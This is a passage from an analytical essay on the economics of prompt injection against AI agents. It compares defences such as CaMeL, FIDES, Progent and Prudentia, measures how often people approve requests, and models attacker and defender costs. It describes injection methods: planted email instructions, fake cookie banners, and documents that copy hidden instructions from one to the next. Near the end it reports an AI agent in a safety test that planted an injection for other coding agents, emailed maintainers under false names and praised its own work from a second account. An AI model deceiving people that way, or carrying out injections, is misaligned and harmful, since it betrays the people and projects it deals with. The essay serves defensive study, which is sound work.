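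Searchlight Cyber reported the flaw to WordPress instead of selling it, so nobody found out what a broker would have paid. The flaw's value to a broker depended almost entirely on secrecy. The company published an advisory on 17 July, and two other firms had rebuilt the attack by the end of that weekend. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* that criminals were using it against large numbers of sites by 21 July.

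For the same reason, we can't infer from the $150 subscriptions what it costs to find an injection. At the $24 per broken task estimated earlier for GPT-5.5, $150 of computing would be enough to break about six tasks. Nobody has shown that a month's subscription produces any injection that works on a current model.

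## What does standing protection cost those who use agents?

People who protect an agent pay for that protection on every task, including the vast majority that contain no attack, whereas a criminal who rents an injection tool can cancel the subscription when it stops making money. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 published defences and found that 33 need computing beyond the agent's own, often because a second language model checks the work. Ten rely on people, for example to write rules or approve transfers of data. Lost work may be the most serious drawback, since 34 of the 41 can't handle tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads.

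### False alarms from filters

A filter on incoming material costs little to run, but someone has to deal with its mistakes. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, ten of which contain an injection, and the filter catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless documents, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Ten in a million is a plausible rate, since Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 124,000.

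If an employee takes three minutes to check each alarm at $100 an hour, the company spends $50,000, or about $5,000 per injection caught. Many of those injections would have failed anyway, and if the agent would have followed only one in 100, the company pays about $500,000 for each hijacking it prevents.

Reducing false alarms would lower the cost far more than catching more injections, which would hardly change it. A filter that caught only 90% of injections but wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless documents would cost about $60 per injection caught. The company could also discard every flagged document without checking it, but that is cheaper than review only if losing a harmless document costs less than $5 on average.

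### Limits on tools

Limits on what an agent may do can also block legitimate work that nobody anticipated. Progent, which restricts tool calls, has a language model write a list of permitted tools and argument values based on the user's request. Ordinary software checks each call against the list, and the model can revise the list as the agent works.

The security company LaunchSafe tested Progent in June 2026 on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and published the results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, compared with 4.2% for fixed attacks and 2.6% for adaptive attacks with it. Progent's effect on ordinary work depended heavily on the job, as the table shows for the standard attack.

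| Tasks | Attack success, without and with Progent | Tasks completed, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0%, 1.9% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3%, 10.8% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Office work | 0%, 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |

In banking, Progent stopped nine in ten of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In office work, it halved the number of completed tasks, although no attacks had succeeded without it. LaunchSafe attributes the lack of successful attacks to small models, which tend to ignore injections when the user only wants something read and summarised. A company could avoid much of this loss by limiting tools only where an agent takes risky actions, but it would have to test this on its own model, since a more capable one might follow injections that Qwen ignored.

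The same test found the 15-fold rise in model calls mentioned earlier, but other measurements of Progent's computing use differ widely. Wang and colleagues found that Progent took 79% of the normal time, because it refused many tasks early. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that it used 2.3 times the normal number of tokens across 15 open models. These measurements mean little without the share of tasks completed, because a defence that refuses tasks early can look efficient.

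The quality of the rules also matters. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the agent's own model wrote Progent's rules, and most of the models were small. The rules were too strict for some legitimate tasks, so the share completed without any attack fell from 59.4% to 43.8%, but they were also too loose to stop 676 of 13,935 attacks.

Agents seem to lose fewer tasks to protection when the rules are better. *AGENTCAP* (2026) presents a design that permits a value whenever trusted material supports it, whereas Progent often permits only values that its model predicted. With GPT-5.4, AGENTCAP reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 33.2% to zero, and the agent completed 75.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 75.7% unprotected. Without an attack, it completed 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. That loss should matter more to most users, because most of their tasks contain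 no attack.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from untrusted text

CaMeL, the design from Google and ETH Zurich described earlier, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

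1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and fetches the email.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
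4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

If a criminal plants text in the email that gives the criminal's address as Bob's, the quarantined model may return that address. But it can only fill in an address, so it can't add a step to the program, such as forwarding the whole mailbox. The final check stops the reminder from going to a stranger without the user's approval.

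Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. CaMeL's developers showed that a criminal could still change the address despite the split, so they added the tags and the policy check to prevent it. The tags and check protect the agent's actions, but injected text can still distort a summary that the user relies on.

### How FIDES tracks where information came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. It gives every piece of data two labels. The first records whether the data is trusted, and anything based on both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The second records who may read the data. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a text based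 on both.

FIDES uses the labels as follows:

1. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable.
3. If the planner needs to see the contents, it can open the variable. From then on, FIDES treats the planner's decisions as untrusted.
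4. Before any consequential action, ordinary software checks the labels. Depending on the action, the policy may require that the planner chose it before reading anything untrusted, or that everyone who receives the data is allowed to read it.

The planner can send three of a user's emails to a colleague without reading them. But to add a calendar entry only when an email requests a meeting, it needs some information from the email. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which is very unlikely to carry an injection, so the policy can let the planner see the answer and continue. Costa and colleagues included this feature in the design but did not test it.

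### What isolation costs in tasks and computing

Both designs stop nearly all attacks in published tests. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open a variable and follow the injected instructions inside it.

FIDES made the agent much less useful with GPT-4o. Without any attack, the share of tasks it completed fell from 75% to 59% in office work, from 70% to 41% in travel, from 99% to 53% in banking and from 93% to 48% in workplace chat. Some banking tasks failed because the user wanted the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocked the payment once the agent had read the file. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of variables or opened them unnecessarily. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did better.

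How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on the model. Its developers reported that, with OpenAI's o3, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes such performance as "comparable", which is fair for a strong model. But across Xu and colleagues' 15 open models, CaMeL completed only 24.9% of tasks when there was no attack, while unprotected agents completed 59.4%. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, 17 of them on one model. Many of the small models couldn't write a program that ran, and one failed 68% of the time.

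According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL needs about 2.8 times the normal number of tokens for a typical AgentDojo task. On the open models it needed 3.3 times as many, partly because it repeatedly tried to repair broken programs. Since it also finished fewer tasks, each task completed under attack took about six times as many tokens as with an unprotected agent.

Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, avoids the extra computing by using fixed rules instead of having the model write a program or a policy. It permits a change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other important detail. It used fewer tokens than an unprotected agent, and no attack succeeded, but it recovered little of the work lost to protection. When there was no attack, it completed only 28.1% of tasks, often failing because the small model left a necessary action out of its plan.

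### When the agent must act on what it reads

Isolation works best when the user's request contains everything the agent needs to make a plan. Many real requests don't, such as the earlier one to set up a program according to its configuration file.

Wang and colleagues found that none of the five main benchmarks they reviewed tests this kind of work, so published completion rates can overstate how useful a defended agent is. When they built a test with such tasks, the defences often missed attacks that stayed within the agent's permitted actions. For example, if the user asks an agent to pay an invoice, a check that the agent is allowed to make payments won't detect that somebody has changed the account number.

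*Trident* (2026), which presents another isolated design, measured how the losses grow as the plan depends more on outside text. The agent completed every run of the two tasks whose plans didn't depend on outside text. On 40 tasks whose plans partly depended on it, the agent completed between 53% and 73% of attacked runs, and only slightly more without an attack. Attacks succeeded most often when outside text determined the whole plan, because the attacker's instructions then resembled the ones the user wanted the agent to follow. *Trident* also examined why designs that fix the plan in advance complete few tasks. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a harmless action only because the action depended on untrusted data.

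Computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen, are an extreme case because they normally look at the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL by having the planner write branches for everything it predicts might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. The best results kept 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie banner to send the agent down a branch that was already in the plan.

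*Twin Agent* (2026) tries a compromise for coding agents, in which one agent explores untrusted material and passes short hints to a second agent that does the work. Longer hints made the second agent more useful but also let more attacks through. In a test of only 20 tasks, the pair cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary coding agent.

### What human approval costs

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison companies often make, between a protected agent and an unrestricted one, is unfair because many real products already ask the user before every consequential action. A good defence can save users time by asking only when an action breaks a rule.

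They tested this with Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that tells the planner what the rules are so that it can plan around them. These are the results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
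| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks with no approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. This is much better than the early FIDES results and suggests that a lot of the lost work came from weak models and poor planning.

The extra computing was cheap compared with people's time. With GPT-4o, a task cost between 0.4 and 1.1 cents for an agent that only tracked labels, and between 3.9 and 6.3 cents for Prudentia. If an approval takes ten seconds of a person's time at $100 an hour, it costs 28 cents, so Prudentia covers its extra computing cost if it saves about one approval in every five tasks. With GPT-5 it saved about one approval in every two tasks, though that model's prices are different.

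Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a document once instead of each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email and the agent does all ten. This avoids nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks an injection in the email has approved the injection too.

#### People approve without looking

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person who sees a malicious request will reject it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt this. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

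Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. During each session, the organisers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most approvals, blocked 89% of the same commands.

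Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, and people might take more care with their own files. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Inattention could also ruin the filter in the earlier example. If employees rejected only 13.6% of the malicious documents the filter flagged, they would stop one or two of the ten injections, and the company would still pay them to review 10,000 harmless documents.

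Frequent approval requests also encourage people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. Users paid more attention to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This suggests it is better to ask users about a few important decisions than about every small one.

A safer design limits the damage even when the user approves everything. In *Trident*'s tests, attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time when the user granted every request, compared with 68.1% for an unprotected agent, so most of the protection came from the design rather than the user's judgement.

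Automatic checks also miss some attacks. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier with help from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the classifier still missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks. In a separate prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with it off, so the test gives little evidence of how much the classifier helps those models. OpenAI's equivalent reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

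### Who pays for protection, and who bears the loss?

The model provider, the company that deploys the agent and the user each pay for different parts of this protection.

| Party | What it pays for | What it may lose if protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Adversarial training, monitoring, and any automatic checks it includes in the price | Customers and reputation |
| Company deploying the agent | Extra tokens, security policies, staff who review alarms, unfinished work | Money, data and its own customers' trust |
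| User | Time spent on approvals, tasks the agent refuses | Money, private data, access to accounts |

The deploying company often pays for labor as well as computing. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write its security policies and keep them up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that sandboxes, which separate an agent from the rest of a computer, are safe but that somebody has to configure them for each new thing the agent needs to do. For a company with 20 agents and frequently changing tools, this work may cost more than the extra tokens.

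Pricing can shift some costs between providers and customers. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on several subscription plans for the tokens its classifier uses, and said it planned to do the same for business and cloud customers. A provider has a reason to make its checks efficient when it pays for them. It has less reason to make a defence cheaper when it bills by the token, because it earns more if a customer adopts a defence that triples token use.

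Users, the deploying company and the provider may each spend too little on protection because they ignore losses that fall on the others. Suppose tighter permissions would cost $50,000 a year and prevent $100,000 of losses, of which $40,000 would fall on users, $40,000 on the company and $20,000 on the provider. Together they would gain $50,000, but none of them would recover the full cost by paying alone. They could agree to share it, but thousands of users can't easily negotiate with a provider, and most don't know how large their risk is.

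Liability rules could change this by making the deploying company cover the whole $100,000, which would give it a clear reason to spend the $50,000. No 2026 law, contract term or insurance condition appears to specify who bears the loss from a prompt injection, so general rules on fraud, contracts and negligence probably decide most cases. In its announcement, Anthropic explains who pays for the classifier but not who covers the loss when a dangerous command gets past it.

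The loss should usually fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The provider is probably best placed to do so for a browser agent it runs centrally, because it can repair the agent for everyone at once. For a private agent with unusually broad permissions, the company that granted them is probably best placed. Making users bear the loss because they clicked "approve" would be a mistake, since six of seven testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

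## Can defenders make attacks cost more than they return?

Defenders can make an attack unprofitable by raising its cost or reducing the gain, but security researchers disagree about whether defenders can do enough of either. Pessimists mostly ask what an attacker could do with enough effort, while optimists ask how much effort would be worthwhile for the attacker.

### The pessimistic argument

An attacker needs only one injection that works, so the defender has to stop all of them. The defender also usually has to move first, which lets the attacker study how a new filter or retrained model responds and revise the attack until something gets through, as Nasr and colleagues did with twelve published defences. The attacker can then use the same injection on everyone who runs that agent. If the vendor blocks it, rewording it may be enough to make it work again.

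Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. He applied this to OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, after Stuckey had promised several overlapping safeguards. Willison worried that these safeguards would create a false sense of security, because a motivated attacker will find any way past them, however obscure.

This is a good argument that a determined attacker can succeed. But a criminal's determination depends on the money, and a criminal is unlikely to keep spending $10,000 per attack to steal $500.

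Willison has since become more optimistic about the models. In June, Willison (2026) described a public challenge by the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval, in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and all failed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%. Willison concluded that the developers' training of the models seemed to be making attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

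In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) also cautions that smaller models might well have failed, and that a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. Attacks can cost the defender money even when they fail. The challenge cost Irarrázaval $500 in model fees, or about eight cents per attempt, and Google suspended the assistant's account because it received so many emails.

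In August, Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the test in which no injection worked against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 and hoped to be wrong.

### Is the imbalance economically unsustainable?

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that one attack technique can compromise thousands of systems while defenders have to block every technique, and that this imbalance is "economically unsustainable" unless developers fundamentally change how agents work. They studied CAI, an open-source framework for agents that test the security of other people's computers. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI.

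The evidence comes from 14 variants of an attack in which a server hijacks the agent examining it. Each variant was tried ten times on unprotected CAI agents, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average.

The experiment shows that unprotected CAI agents were very easy to hijack, but Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning give no figures for the cost of developing the attacks, the value of a hijacked agent or the cost of defending one. CAI is also an unusually easy target because its agents look for weaknesses on strangers' servers and run commands to exploit them. An agent that summarises email has much less reason to run a command it finds in a message.

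In the same experiment, none of the 140 attempts succeeded with new safeguards switched on, which could support the opposite conclusion. The safeguards added only about 12 milliseconds of delay and raised processor use from 23.4% to 25.1%. But some safeguards look for patterns found in the test attacks, and Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning report no attempt to revise the attacks to get around them. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether attackers or defenders would spend more in a longer contest.

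### The optimistic argument

OpenAI doesn't expect to stop every prompt injection. In its December 2025 article on Atlas, it compared injections to online scams, which have never gone away, and said it aimed to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". It expects to stay ahead of attackers because it can see inside its own models, knows its own defences and has a lot of computing power. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* similarly argues that several layers of defence should force attackers to use methods that are easier to notice or need more resources.

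A provider can also spread the cost of defence over all its users. If a year of automated testing and retraining cost $50 million and protected 100 million people, the cost would be 50 cents per person. Criminals can share costs too by copying one another's work, but an injection that many of them use is easier for the provider to notice.

Providers can also limit what a hijacked agent can do, so that an injection they miss does less damage. Users can help by giving narrow instructions. OpenAI advises against asking an agent to review all your emails and do whatever is needed, because broad requests make it easier for an injection to influence the agent.

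The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. People can learn to resist scams, which exploit human weaknesses, but users can't fix the technical flaw that injections exploit. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility from OpenAI to its users. This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI assigns responsibility, but it doesn't refute the economic argument, because a criminal who loses money on an attack has a reason to stop whether the weakness is in a person or a machine.

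### Finding injections before attackers do

OpenAI's repair loop depends on finding injections before criminals do. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) analyse this race mathematically in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender first chooses how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker then decides how much to spend on searching for weaknesses.

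If the defender finds the weakness first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, they earn money until the defender repairs it. A rational attacker won't start searching when

*D* × *M* ≥ *E* × *S*

- *D* is the rate at which the defender finds the weakness, in discoveries per day.
- *M* is the rate at which the defender repairs it once an attack has begun, in repairs per day.
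- *E* is what the attacker earns per day while the injection works.
- *S* is the discovery rate that the attacker gets for each dollar spent on searching.

Suppose a working injection earns $1,000 a day, and each $1,000 spent on searching gives the attacker a discovery rate of one per ten days, so *E* × *S* is 0.1. A defender who takes ten days on average to find the weakness and one day to repair it has a *D* of 0.1 and an *M* of 1. Their product is also 0.1, which is just enough to deter the attacker. If repairs took two days, the defender would need to find the weakness in five days on average.

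In the break-even condition, faster repair lowers *N*, the number of agents the injection reaches. When the defender searches better, the attacker is more likely to pay the discovery cost, *F*, and earn nothing.

In the model, the amount of attack activity can also be a misleading measure of a defence. When the defender finds weaknesses faster, an attacker may at first search harder to keep up, even though the chance of a successful attack doesn't rise.

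#### Deterrence may cost too much

A defender may be better off tolerating some attacks even when it could deter them all. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, a defender who spends nothing extra expects a loss of 4 units. Their formulas imply that full deterrence would cost about 3.4 units. The defender does best by spending 1.4 units and accepting an expected loss of 1.6, for a total of 3.0. The attacker then succeeds a third of the time, compared with half the time without the extra spending.

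Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and didn't base them on real attacks, but the example supports the earlier point that leaving a weakness unfixed can be rational.

#### The supply of injections

This model covers a race over a single weakness. Majumdar and Chavan separately address pessimists' worry that the supply of weaknesses is endless. The defender will eventually block every attack if the list of possible attacks is finite, testing always has some chance of finding each remaining one, and every repair works and lasts. If the list instead keeps growing, for example because agents can read ever longer documents, the defender will eventually block each particular attack, but there may always be others that still work.

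How quickly a defender can block every attack depends mainly on how much each repair covers. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in ten families, and the defender tests one at random each day. Blocking them all would take about 7,500 days if each repair stopped only the attack found that day, but about 29 days if each repair stopped that attack's whole family. Training on varied attacks may bring defenders closer to the faster rate.

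Real repairs don't always last, however, as the loss of Bankr's rule against acting on Grok's replies showed.

### What happens when the attacker has a stronger model?

Better models help attackers who use AI to search for injections, just as they help defenders. In a study published in November, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens as both sides improve.

In each of 100 artificial scenarios, an agent has tools for two unrelated kinds of work and a request that requires only one of them. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the injection is in the booking system's reply. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health app.

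The attackers' goals were deliberately random and mostly harmless. A model might refuse to delete somebody's files because doing so is harmful, even if it would otherwise follow the injected instructions, so a harmless goal shows more directly whether the model follows a stranger's instructions. Kurakin and colleagues also note that a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to a serious attack.

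The attacker was a group of cooperating AI agents that could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Google switched off the safety classifiers and injection defences that normally surround Gemini. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted the full 320 |
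|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Even an attacker running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest of the four Gemini models, broke each of them in more than 90% of scenarios within 150 attempts.

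Argon's results got worse as the attacker persisted. The attacker broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, it would have broken about 26 within 320. The difference could be partly chance, but there was no sign of successes levelling off with more attempts, as they do in Anthropic's system cards.

Kurakin and colleagues don't give prices. If each attempt cost 15 cents, the highest average in the *SecPO* tests, a full search would cost $48. Attacking all 100 scenarios would cost at most $4,800, or about $140 for each one broken. The real cost could be higher, since the attacker ran on one of the best models available.

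#### How far the results apply to real products

These results are for the model alone, but a real Gemini agent has other protection. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo tasks, with Gemini 3.6 Flash's usual outside defences switched on, an attacker running on GLM-5.3 broke only six of the tasks within 25 attempts. In the main test, the same attacker broke about 89% of scenarios against the same model within 150 attempts. The two tests used different tasks, goals and numbers of attempts, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the outside defences.

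The main test also counted an attack as successful after a single wrong step. Stealing money or data often takes several steps, and each gives the agent another chance to notice that something is wrong.

But the study gives a reason not to trust a benchmark just because older attacks no longer work on it. Fewer than 1% of the injections that people wrote for Gray Swan's arena work on recent Gemini models, yet a stronger attacker still found many that worked on Argon.

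#### When both sides have the same model

The next table rearranges some of the results by how the attacker's model compares with the defender's. It shows the share of scenarios in which the defender resisted 150 attempts.

| Model under attack | Attacker one model older | Same model | Attacker one model newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not tested | 17% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% |
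| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | Not tested |

When attacker and defender used the same model, resistance rose from 17% with Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% with Argon, so defence improved faster than attack over these four models. Differences of a few percentage points in the table could be chance, and four models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

Defenders who don't upgrade their models are much worse off. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attackers using any of the three Flash models in at least 73% of scenarios, but in only 34% when the attacker used Argon. Once criminals can use a stronger model, every agent still running on an older one becomes easier to attack, so the cost of upgrading becomes part of the cost of defence.

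#### When defenders get the model first

Attackers running on the three Flash models never hijacked Argon within 150 attempts, though in another set of runs it resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash 99.1% of the time. It resisted attackers running on open-weight models between 96.7% and 100% of the time. An attacker with only these weaker models would therefore find Argon much harder to hijack.

Google already gives some defenders a head start. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google released Argon first to a selected group of cyber defenders. They could use the time to look for injections that work on their own agents. This would help most if they also fixed those agents before attackers got the model.

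Kurakin and colleagues also measured how much it helps an attacker to read a model's hidden reasoning, as a provider's own testers can. Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92% when the Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker could see Argon's reasoning.

How long a head start lasts depends on when attackers get a comparable model. A provider can make its own model refuse to help write injections, but it can't do the same with another company's open-weight model. Such refusals help for now, because the open-weight models were far less successful at attacking Argon than Argon itself was.

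### Mass fraud against ordinary users

A criminal who attacks ordinary users needs a large *N*, because the gain per success, *v*, is usually small. Here the defender can change almost every term. Campaign blocking lowers *N*, training lowers the chance of success per exposure, *p*, and payment checks lower *v*. In the invented example used throughout, each success earns $5. If banks reversed four payments in five, the average gain would fall to $1. Each delivery would then earn one cent and cost one cent, so the attacker could never recover the discovery cost, no matter how many agents read the injection.

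Improving the best models helps less if many people keep using weak ones. Suppose better training cuts the attack's success rate *p* from 1% to 0.01% for 70% of agents, while the other 30% stay at 1%. The break-even point rises from 25,000 deliveries to about 190,000, which a large campaign might still reach. If all agents had the better training, each delivery would cost a cent and earn a twentieth of a cent, so the attack would never break even.

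If delivery were free, the break-even point for the same mixture of strong and weak agents would fall to about 65,000, which would favour the attacker. In July, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word, discovered by Håkon Måløy, in which the assistant copies hidden instructions from one document into the next. Each new document can spread the attack at no cost to the attacker. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but according to Willison it had none that stopped every version of the attack. Such an attack may be easier to detect if every copy contains similar text, but a provider can only find the copies it can inspect.

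The most important missing evidence is the real value of *p*, because laboratory tests measure only how often agents obey an attacker's instructions. Providers may have much of the other missing evidence in their records, but they haven't published it. Without those figures, the small number of confirmed losses could mean that mass fraud is unprofitable or that few criminals have seriously tried it.

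### A targeted attack on a company

Campaign blocking does little against a targeted attack, so a company mainly has to lower *v* by limiting what its agent can do, or raise *F* by making the agent harder to copy and practise on.

Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 building a copy of a company's invoice agent and finding an injection that works on it. The attacker estimates a 20% chance that the injection will also work on the real agent, so the attack pays only if success is worth more than $50,000. If the agent can pay a new supplier at most $5,000 without staff approval, the expected return is $1,000. The attacker could send more invoices, but each one would give the company another chance to notice.

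But a company can easily underestimate *v*, as Cline did with an agent that had few formal permissions. A payment limit wouldn't have protected Cline's publishing credentials.

#### Cheap attacks and expensive checks

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) measured what attackers and defenders spend in a closely related attack. Some companies use AI to read bug reports and write fixes, and a false report can trick such a system into making the software less secure. The false reports led to a change the attacker wanted in 90% of cases. Writing one with a language model cost about 0.03 cents. The best automatic check cost about 0.27 cents per report, nine times as much, and caught only 47% of the false ones.

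That ratio overstates the company's disadvantage. Each AI repair of a reported bug cost an average of 87 cents, so the check added only about 0.3% to the bill. The check's main weakness was that it missed more than half the false reports. The attacker's 0.03 cents covered only writing the report. To profit, an attacker would still need the company to release the altered code and would then have to exploit it.

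#### Whether targeted attacks are getting cheaper

AI may also reduce the labour that a targeted attack needs. In July, the UK AI Security Institute accidentally let AI agents attack real people and organisations during a test in which it had turned off the developers' safety classifiers. According to Willison, one agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It planted an injection for other coding agents, emailed the project's maintainers under false names and used a second account to praise its own work. The attack failed because a person noticed the malicious code and publicly warned against accepting it, but the agent had done a lot of research and writing that a human attacker would previously have had to do.

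Attackers can also use other methods if injections become too expensive. In August, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code that worked 80% of the time despite the tool's automatic checks. A reader pointed out to Willison that the model was tricked through files it had downloaded and never mistook a stranger's text for an instruction. Training against injections might therefore not have helped. Willison agreed with Rehberger's advice to run such agents in a sandbox, away from passwords and other credentials.

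#### What companies don't know

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests agents on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. This is useful evidence that business agents remain vulnerable, but PromptArmor has an interest in finding such weaknesses, and the benchmark doesn't show whether an attack would earn more than it costs.

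A company would need to know how often an injection developed on a copy of its agent also works on the real one, how many failed attempts its staff would notice, and how much an attacker could gain from everything the agent can reach. It could measure the first two by hiring testers who start without inside knowledge and recording how long they take. Most published tests give the attacker much more information than these testers would have.

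### A state attacker that doesn't need a profit

Government spies don't need to make money from an attack, but they still have budgets and other ways to get the information or access they want. For them, *v* is what they would pay for it. Brokers offer millions for iPhone exploits, which suggests how high *v* can be.

Suppose a state would pay $5 million to read an official's messages. Raising the cost of finding a working injection from $1,000 to $100,000 would stop many criminals but hardly affect this attacker. Even at the higher cost, if delivery were free, the attack would be worth trying at any chance of success above 2%.

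The defender's best option is to reduce *v* by keeping valuable secrets away from any agent that reads outside material. If an agent needs both, a design that separates them can prevent many attacks, however much the attacker spends on wording. But a state may also look for flaws in the software that enforces the separation, so some risk remains.

States also have reasons other than money to avoid detection. An exposed operation may warn the target, reveal other operations and cause a diplomatic dispute. Monitoring can therefore discourage repeated attempts even when the state could easily afford them. It works less well against a state that doesn't mind being caught or can practise in private.

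Giving defenders the best models first would probably help less against a state than against criminals. A state may have strong models of its own, and it can run open-weight models without any provider seeing what it does. In Google DeepMind's study, Argon resisted open-weight models in nearly every scenario, but each attack was limited to 150 attempts. At the assumed 15 cents per attempt, 150 attempts cost about $22, and a state could make 100,000 for $15,000.

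No published test measures how often a leading model with all its outside safeguards would withstand a search of that size, or months of work by a skilled team. Nobody has publicly linked a state to any of the injections described earlier. Successful spies have good reason to keep such attacks secret, so the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence here than for fraud, where victims can see that their money is gone.
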